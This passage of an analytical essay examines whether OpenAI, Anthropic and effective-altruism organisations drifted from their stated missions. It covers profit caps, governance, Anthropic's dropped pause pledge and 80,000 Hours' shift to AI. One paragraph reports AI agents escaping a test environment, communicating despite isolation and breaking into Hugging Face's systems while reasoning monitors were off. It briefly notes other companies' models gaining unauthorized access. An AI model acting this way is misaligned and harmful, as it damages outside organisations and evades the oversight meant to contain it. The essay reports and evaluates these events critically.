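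The other deletion, of the promise to be unconstrained by a need for financial return, matters more. The promise dates from the founding announcement, and the Charter does not repeat it. In 2019 OpenAI took on investors who expected a return, but it kept the phrase in its tax filings for years afterward. The official statement changed long after the conduct did, as happened at the hospital Perrow studied.

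"Benefits all of humanity" is a very intangible goal, but the Charter also makes a fairly concrete commitment: if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. However, OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival qualified, and Not For Private Gain notes that the commitment is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would need to be to bind the company legally. Musk's lawyers also accused OpenAI of abandoning its early commitment to open-source work, but this charge is weaker because the Charter had already warned that safety and security concerns would reduce publication.

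OpenAI's most specific promises were about money and control, and critics can check each of them. From 2019 it told the public that investors' profits were capped, that the nonprofit was in charge, and that only the nonprofit would govern AGI.

### Profit caps and nonprofit control

OpenAI denies that it departed from its mission. In *Built to benefit everyone*, its chair, Taylor (2025), writes that OpenAI remains a nonprofit with the same purpose, and that the Foundation's stake will gain value as the company grows and pay for more philanthropy.

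Whether the Foundation gained or lost money depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. OpenAI has not disclosed the details of the caps, but suppose for illustration that they had entitled investors and employees to at most $1 trillion in total. If the business ends up worth $500 billion, the nonprofit's old 2 percent would have brought it $10 billion, while 26 percent brings it $130 billion. If the business ends up worth $5 trillion, the caps would have left the nonprofit $4 trillion, while 26 percent brings it $1.3 trillion. The nonprofit would receive the same amount under either arrangement if the business were worth about $1.35 trillion. The warrant would raise the 26 percent figures, and selling more shares to investors would lower them.

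The Foundation therefore has a better claim if OpenAI is moderately successful, but probably a worse one if it is extraordinarily successful. OpenAI had presented the caps as a safeguard for the extraordinary case, in which AGI might produce so much wealth that a few shareholders should not keep it. Ending the caps is a real departure, even though the Foundation is far richer now than when they were in place.

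The nonprofit also lost its right to govern AGI. Under the old structure, Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, so the nonprofit could have chosen not to commercialize it. That exclusion is gone, so on this point OpenAI did the opposite of what it had promised.

OpenAI has a better defense on control. The Foundation appoints every director of the company and can remove any of them. However, most Foundation directors sit on both boards, so they are largely supervising themselves. OpenAI says the overlap avoids fragmented governance. The old arrangement was also weaker than it looked on paper. In 2023, the board had full legal control and dismissed Altman, but he was reinstated within a week.

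### Capital and investor pressure

OpenAI says it restructured because it needed capital. Altman said a simpler structure would make it easier to raise money and buy other companies. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* quotes a statement in which OpenAI argued that the capped-profit form made sense when one AGI effort seemed likely to dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies".

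Investors had also made the change a condition of their funding. According to Ebrahim, the $6.6 billion that OpenAI raised in late 2024 would have become debt unless it converted to a more traditional for-profit business. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* reports that a later round led by the Japanese group SoftBank required a restructuring by the end of 2025, and tens of billions of dollars depended on meeting such deadlines. Two months after the restructuring, SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment.

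The timing supports OpenAI's case for having a for-profit arm, since the founders decided they needed one in 2017, when they had no outside shareholders to please. The critics have a stronger case on the profit caps, which OpenAI kept for five years and agreed to drop around the time investors made their money conditional on restructuring. OpenAI may be sincere in its argument about many AGI companies, but it is also partly describing the pressure it faced, because investors could put the same money into a rival without caps. OpenAI would probably have kept some form of cap if its investors had been willing to accept one.

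The attorneys general kept investors from getting everything they wanted. Delaware law makes the attorney general the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity, and the office could go to court. The people served by microfinance usually have no such representative. Altman also said he was "happy not to have" the money of investors who did not care about the mission.

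Selznick's mechanism fits this history much better than Merton's. OpenAI rewrote its rules, rather than clinging to them, whenever they got in the way of raising money. The pressure to rewrite them came from the needs of running the organization. Building AGI required computers and researchers, which required investors and stock for employees. The board could fire Altman, but by 2023 it could not override the interests of investors and employees, because it could not run a leading laboratory without them.

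A purely Selznickian account of the change leaves out who gained, which was also Colignon's complaint about Selznick's account of the TVA. OpenAI's founders had fought over control since 2017. Brockman wrote in his journal in the early days that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out. Altman and Brockman testified that Musk had demanded control himself and stopped funding the venture when they refused. A change that seems to have come from the organization's needs may partly have come from one faction's victory over another.

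### Whether the mission is served worse

The critics' main evidence is an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. Not For Private Gain (2026), which in September reviewed OpenAI's compliance with the restructuring conditions, reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that around 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that there was no need to stop it. The monitors that read the models' reasoning were not running on these tests, and OpenAI took a week to realize that its models were responsible.

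The coalition rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that directors consider only the mission in safety matters. That rating fits the evidence, because the incident shows serious carelessness, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether a director or manager put profit first, or whether the safety committee heard about the earlier warnings. Models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, though the coalition considers OpenAI's case the most serious. Since those companies had similar failures without going through this restructuring, the restructuring is unlikely to fully explain OpenAI's.

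*OpenAI Report Card* (October 2026) is harsher. It criticizes OpenAI for dissolving four safety-focused teams in roughly two years, but two of them, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, were gone by the end of 2024, when the caps and the old form of nonprofit control were still in place. Its evidence on conflicts of interest is more relevant to the new structure. About two months after the agreement with California, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and the board member Adam D'Angelo held personal stakes.

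Some of the safeguards have worked. Kolter testified at the Musk trial that his committee had twice formally requested delays to models and met no pushback. On September 9, 2026, Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, joined the Foundation's board but not the company's. The *Report Card* dismisses the appointment as the bare minimum, made six weeks before the deadline and during an uproar over safety. But the agreement did not require a safety expert, and OpenAI could have met the deadline by moving an existing director off the company's board. The appointment may be cooptation in Selznick's sense, but the outsiders the TVA coopted did change its policy, and Christiano may change OpenAI's.

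OpenAI had also slowed some of its own work. Not For Private Gain reports that in August the company announced that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached the "critical" level of cyber capability in its risk framework, and that it would slow the model's training while it adopted new safeguards. Slowing down risks falling behind other laboratories, so this counts in OpenAI's favor. But the company restarted its largest training run on August 28, and after the Hugging Face attack it had commercial reasons to be careful whatever its corporate structure.

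OpenAI's answer also rests on the Foundation's wealth. By September 2026 the Foundation's stake was worth close to $200 billion, and it had committed $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. Not For Private Gain accepts that these causes fit the mission but objects to the pace. In March the Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion over the next year, about half a percent of its stake, whereas a private foundation would have to pay out 5 percent. Some of the delay is excusable, because shares in an unlisted company are hard to turn into cash quickly. The coalition's more serious worry is that the Foundation will neglect its power over the company. It found no public sign that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Taylor testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" while the company "ensures safety".

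None of this shows how OpenAI would have behaved if it had kept the caps. It might have lost its investors and fallen behind. That would have hurt the mission only if the laboratories that overtook it were less careful, since the Charter counts the mission as fulfilled if OpenAI's work helps others build beneficial AGI. Robert Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, told Axios in 2025 that OpenAI had subordinated safety far more than Microsoft or Google had. If he is right, a smaller OpenAI might have served humanity better. But he was describing OpenAI with the caps still in place, so his criticism is also a reason to doubt that keeping the old structure would have protected the mission.

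## Openly announced changes of course: Anthropic and effective altruism organizations

The AI company Anthropic and the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours announced some of their largest changes and published their reasons. OpenAI, by contrast, kept promising in its tax filings to be unconstrained by financial return for years after it had taken on investors. Announcing and explaining changes makes them easier to judge, but it doesn't settle whether they are drift, because leaders who give way to pressure can also write good explanations and believe them.

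A change of course is a revised judgment about means if someone who cared only about the mission, and had no stake in the organization, would have made it on the same evidence. It is drift if it depends on the organization's own needs. The two are hard to separate in practice because an organization's survival may serve its mission, and its leaders can then defend almost any concession as a choice of means. It helps to ask whether the reason for the change was new, especially when the organization had promised to accept a disadvantage later. Such a promise is meant to hold when it becomes inconvenient, so inconvenience that everyone foresaw is a poor reason to drop it.

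### Who controls Anthropic

Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough, though some former employees also mention personal conflicts. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as OpenAI's business now is, and its stated mission is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. By law, the directors decide how to weigh the mission against stockholders' financial interests.

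Anthropic therefore added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company and hold a special class of shares that lets them elect directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan for the Trust to choose one of five directors at first and eventually three. By October 2026 it had the right to fill four of seven seats, one of them vacant, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

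Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 gave the founders a further source of power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, sets out who votes on what:

| Shares | Holder | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Class A | Public and other investors | One vote per share |
| Class N | Mainly strategic business partners | Generally no vote |
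| Class F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the election of directors the Trust does not choose |
| Class T | The Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| Class E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on certain limited matters |

On paper, people who bought shares in the offering can neither replace the managers nor outvote the Trust. This structure protects strongly against impatient shareholders but much less against insiders. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. At OpenAI in 2023, the staff were largely responsible for defeating a board with full legal control, and Anthropic's staff also have a financial interest in the company's success. The agreement governing the Trust is not public, loops adds, so outsiders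 can't check exactly how its power could end.

### The promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for limiting catastrophic risks. The policy defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each one required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

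Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment. It contains recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, regular risk reports with provisions for external review, and an appendix of commitments relating to competitors. Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reports. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

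The executive's argument is about means. If rivals carry on regardless, a company that pauses alone gives up its influence and may make nobody safer. But Anthropic knew about competition long before 2026. Its founders had come from a competitor, and its 2023 policy allowed for a substantial loosening only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly. Anthropic may have hoped that other companies and governments would take on similar obligations, and to some extent they did. GovAI notes that frameworks like Anthropic's became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Those laws don't oblige every developer to pause at the thresholds Anthropic had set itself, however, so the company can fairly say that it was still alone on the obligation that mattered.

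The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes the danger of accepting this argument. When one company loosens its commitments, AI development speeds up, which gives every company more reason to loosen further. Each step can make sense for the company that takes it and still leave all of them worse off.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, makes a different objection. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she says that Anthropic always fell short on preventing harm, focused too much on future catastrophes, and was now dropping a "veneer of safety". If she is right, Anthropic changed its professed goals in 2026 but not its operative ones, so any drift happened earlier. But her evidence is mainly about fraud, malware and data theft, which the pause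 commitment was not designed to prevent.

Anthropic broke a specific promise and gave competitive pressure as the reason. Whether this was drift depends on whether the company was protecting its own interests or acting on a sincere estimate of what pausing alone would achieve. The public record can't show which, because either motive would have led to the same decision.

### A share offering and a protest

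On November 19, 2026, Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The day before, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, had published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement soon had more than 1,000 signatures.

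*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) lists the Center's three charges against Anthropic. The first is that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, but presents it to investors as a core advantage. The second is that it weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the third is that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The charge about self-improvement is the strongest. In Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, Anthropic makes self-improvement the core of its business plan and warns that without it the company will lose to its rivals. The charge about the policy is right in substance, but the statement goes too far in saying that Anthropic "quietly" weakened its pledges. Anthropic announced version 3.0 in a public post and publishes marked-up copies showing what changed in later versions.

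The evidence for the lobbying charge is mixed. In October 2026, a draft bill leaked that Anthropic had shared with Congress. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) judged it stronger than the main existing bill in some ways and weaker in others. It also found the draft not clearly better than no law, because it would have overridden so much state law. Dario Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better. He also pointed out that Anthropic had played a key role in passing California's AI safety law, SB 53, and had argued for a stronger version.

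The range of signatories makes the statement newsworthy but doesn't add much to the case for drift. They include AI safety researchers and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible and presumably doesn't object to Anthropic's speed. They share a distrust of a company that seeks power in the name of the greater good. Former sympathizers are more informative witnesses. Nolan reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September over safety, joined more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters on the day of the offering. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told her that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company "most likely" to "get everyone killed".

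### The case for staying at the frontier

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, replies that Anthropic has had the same strategy, a "Race to the Top", since its founding. Anthropic is meant to show that careful practices are compatible with commercial success, so that other companies copy them to compete for staff and customers. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in that practice. He admits that the strategy works better for a company in the lead, but that being in the lead also speeds up the field.

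On this account, building the most powerful models and raising $81 billion are means to the mission, and critics have mistaken them for a departure from it. Amodei also lists choices that cost Anthropic money, including strict safeguards against biological weapons, a delay to its Mythos model and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices were expensive but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

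The essay proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the most advanced AI. Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with embedded evaluators, but according to Mowshowitz, the S-1 makes clear that the company won't slow down alone.

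Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals have met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Stanton (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that their prospects may improve in January, when Democrats take control of Congress. A company that wanted to slow down but couldn't do so alone without losing ground to competitors would ask for a law that binds everyone, but so would a market leader that expected the law to protect its lead. Anthropic's conduct once a strict bill has a real chance of passing will be better evidence of its motives than the essay is.

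Amodei claims that the world faces less risk from AI than it would if Anthropic didn't exist. This can't be tested directly, because nobody can observe the world without Anthropic, but it implies that rivals will adopt Anthropic's safety practices and keep them. The claim is supported by the laws that grew out of frameworks like Anthropic's. It is also supported by a finding in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that OpenAI now leads the industry in risk assessment, since Amodei wants rivals to catch up on safety.

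Other evidence counts against it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covers the same index, which reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, signed the statement against Anthropic, so the institute isn't a neutral judge, but anyone can check the changes it describes. If Anthropic has as much influence on its rivals as Amodei believes, we would expect them to copy its retreats as well as its safeguards. If rivals weakened their own commitments and cited version 3.0 as a precedent, that would be direct evidence against his strategy.

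Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he doesn't say what evidence would persuade it or who would decide. The old policy partly answered these questions by tying a pause to specific capabilities and safeguards, so an outsider could in principle have caught Anthropic breaking it. Version 3.0 removed that trigger, and with it one of the best tests of whether staying at the frontier still serves the mission. Embedded evaluators could partly restore that test if they are free to publish what they find.

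### Three companies, three legal forms

On the day of Anthropic's offering, the AI Now Institute published a comparison of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) examines each company's legal structure and conduct to see whether the structure makes any difference. Google is an ordinary for-profit corporation. OpenAI went from nonprofit to capped-profit company to PBC, and Anthropic combines a PBC with its Trust. All three say they want AI to benefit humanity, but Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, finds that they "move to the beat of the market" and resolve any tension with that aim in favor of financial interest.

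If companies with such different structures behave alike, that is good evidence that an unusual legal form doesn't by itself protect a mission. It is weaker evidence that structure makes no difference, because all three companies need enormous sums for computing, and a trust that fails under this much financial pressure might work under less. Founders also choose their company's form, so it is hard to separate the effect of the form from the effect of the people who chose it.

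The claim that the companies resolve *any* tension in favor of money rests on only three cases, and a single counterexample would also disprove it. Possible counterexamples include Anthropic's refusal to sell to companies based in China and the two model delays that OpenAI's safety committee obtained. A defender of Lévesque could reply that both companies had commercial reasons to look responsible. But if every choice that loses money counts as good marketing, no conduct could count against the finding, and critics make the same complaint about Amodei's strategy.

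### From global poverty to AI

Many of Anthropic's early employees came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and then do it. In its early years, EA was best known for urging people to give to cost-effective charities that fight poverty and disease. Giving What We Can, founded in Oxford in 2009, at first asked members to pledge a tenth of their income to fighting poverty in poor countries, but later widened the pledge to any cause that improves others' lives. Critics accuse EA, too, of drift, saying it won its supporters with malaria nets and then used their goodwill to promote speculative worries about AI.

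This claim is overstated if it is meant to describe the whole movement. GiveWell, a charity evaluator closely tied to EA, still directs hundreds of millions of dollars a year to global health. The test, as with the microfinance lenders, is whether the new work crowds out the old. A movement that adds work on AI while continuing its work on poverty devotes a smaller share of its effort to the poor, but it has not abandoned them.

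The charge is stronger against a single organization with a limited staff. 80,000 Hours, founded in 2011, advises people on how to do good with their careers. In March 2025 it announced that it would focus on helping people make the transition to AGI go well. It gave three main reasons: companies could plausibly build AGI by 2030, the risks were serious, and few people were working on them. It would keep its existing articles and podcasts on other problems available but put most of its new effort into AI.

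Some members of the EA community objected that 80,000 Hours was an entry point to the whole movement, and that people interested in global health or animal welfare would now find less help there. Others thought the organization was relying too heavily on an uncertain forecast, or worried that its name and reputation would still lead newcomers to expect general career advice.

These are good objections to the strategy, but they don't make a strong case for drift. 80,000 Hours had ranked AI among the most pressing problems for years, so the decision extended a view it already held. Its largest funder, Open Philanthropy, also gave priority to AI, so resource dependence is possible, but to show it, critics would need evidence that 80,000 Hours changed its ranking to suit the funder. Agreement between the two is not enough, since they drew on the same arguments and often the same people. The forecast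 was also specific enough to check. AI has advanced quickly since the announcement, which makes the decision look better than it did in 2025. If progress stalls and AGI still looks distant in 2030, an organization that follows the evidence should widen its focus again.

### Epoch AI and Mechanize

In April 2025, three researchers, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, left Epoch AI and launched Mechanize, a company that builds simulated workplaces for training AI agents. Mechanize's declared aim is to automate all work in the economy. Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks trends in AI, such as the computing power used to train models, and Open Philanthropy was a major funder. Critics in the AI safety community complained that money given to make AI safer had paid for expertise that would now speed up its development.

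The founders of Mechanize expect full automation to make people vastly richer, and they consider an AI catastrophe less likely than their critics do. Many of the critics' complaints are about this disagreement. The case that Epoch drifted from its mission is weak, because its stated purpose was to inform people about the course of AI, and it never promised to slow AI down. Some donors may have assumed that better information would favor caution, but that assumption was not part of Epoch's mission. The views of departing staff also don't show that the organization they left has changed. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they wanted more caution, and nobody concludes from this that OpenAI had become more cautious.

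An earlier episode is better evidence because it concerns Epoch's own conduct. OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems. Epoch did not disclose the funding until December 2024, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about it. Epoch admitted that it should have been more open. A research institute that withholds such a fact at a company's request gives up some of the independence that makes its information useful, and resource dependence usually begins this way.

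### Can a mission to do the most good be violated?

Defenders of EA organizations argue that changing causes is part of the mission. A group that sets out to do the most good has promised a way of choosing causes rather than any particular cause. If it became convinced that AI threatened everyone alive but stayed with malaria nets out of habit, it would be treating a means as an end, like Merton's officials. On this view, changing causes isn't even goal succession, because the goal stays the same.

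The objection is that almost no conduct could violate so broad a mission. An EA organization could fund malaria nets, AI safety research or even an AI company, and describe each as its best estimate of how to do the most good. That goal is also very intangible, so money raised or people placed in jobs can easily replace it. Nor does the mission protect any particular group. A malaria charity that moved into AI would have to explain itself to people who need nets, but an EA organization could make the same move without breaking a promise to them.

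The defenders are right that a change of cause alone does not show drift from this mission. But the mission does require an organization to compare causes honestly and act on the result, even if it loses donors, staff or prestige. An EA organization would violate the mission by hiding estimates that embarrassed a funder, or by keeping a cause after its own reasons for choosing it had failed. Critics can look for such conduct in grant records and in the estimates an organization published before and after a change. The most persuasive sign of good faith would be a change of cause that left the organization smaller or poorer. The move to AI is weaker evidence of good faith, because money and influence were growing in that field.
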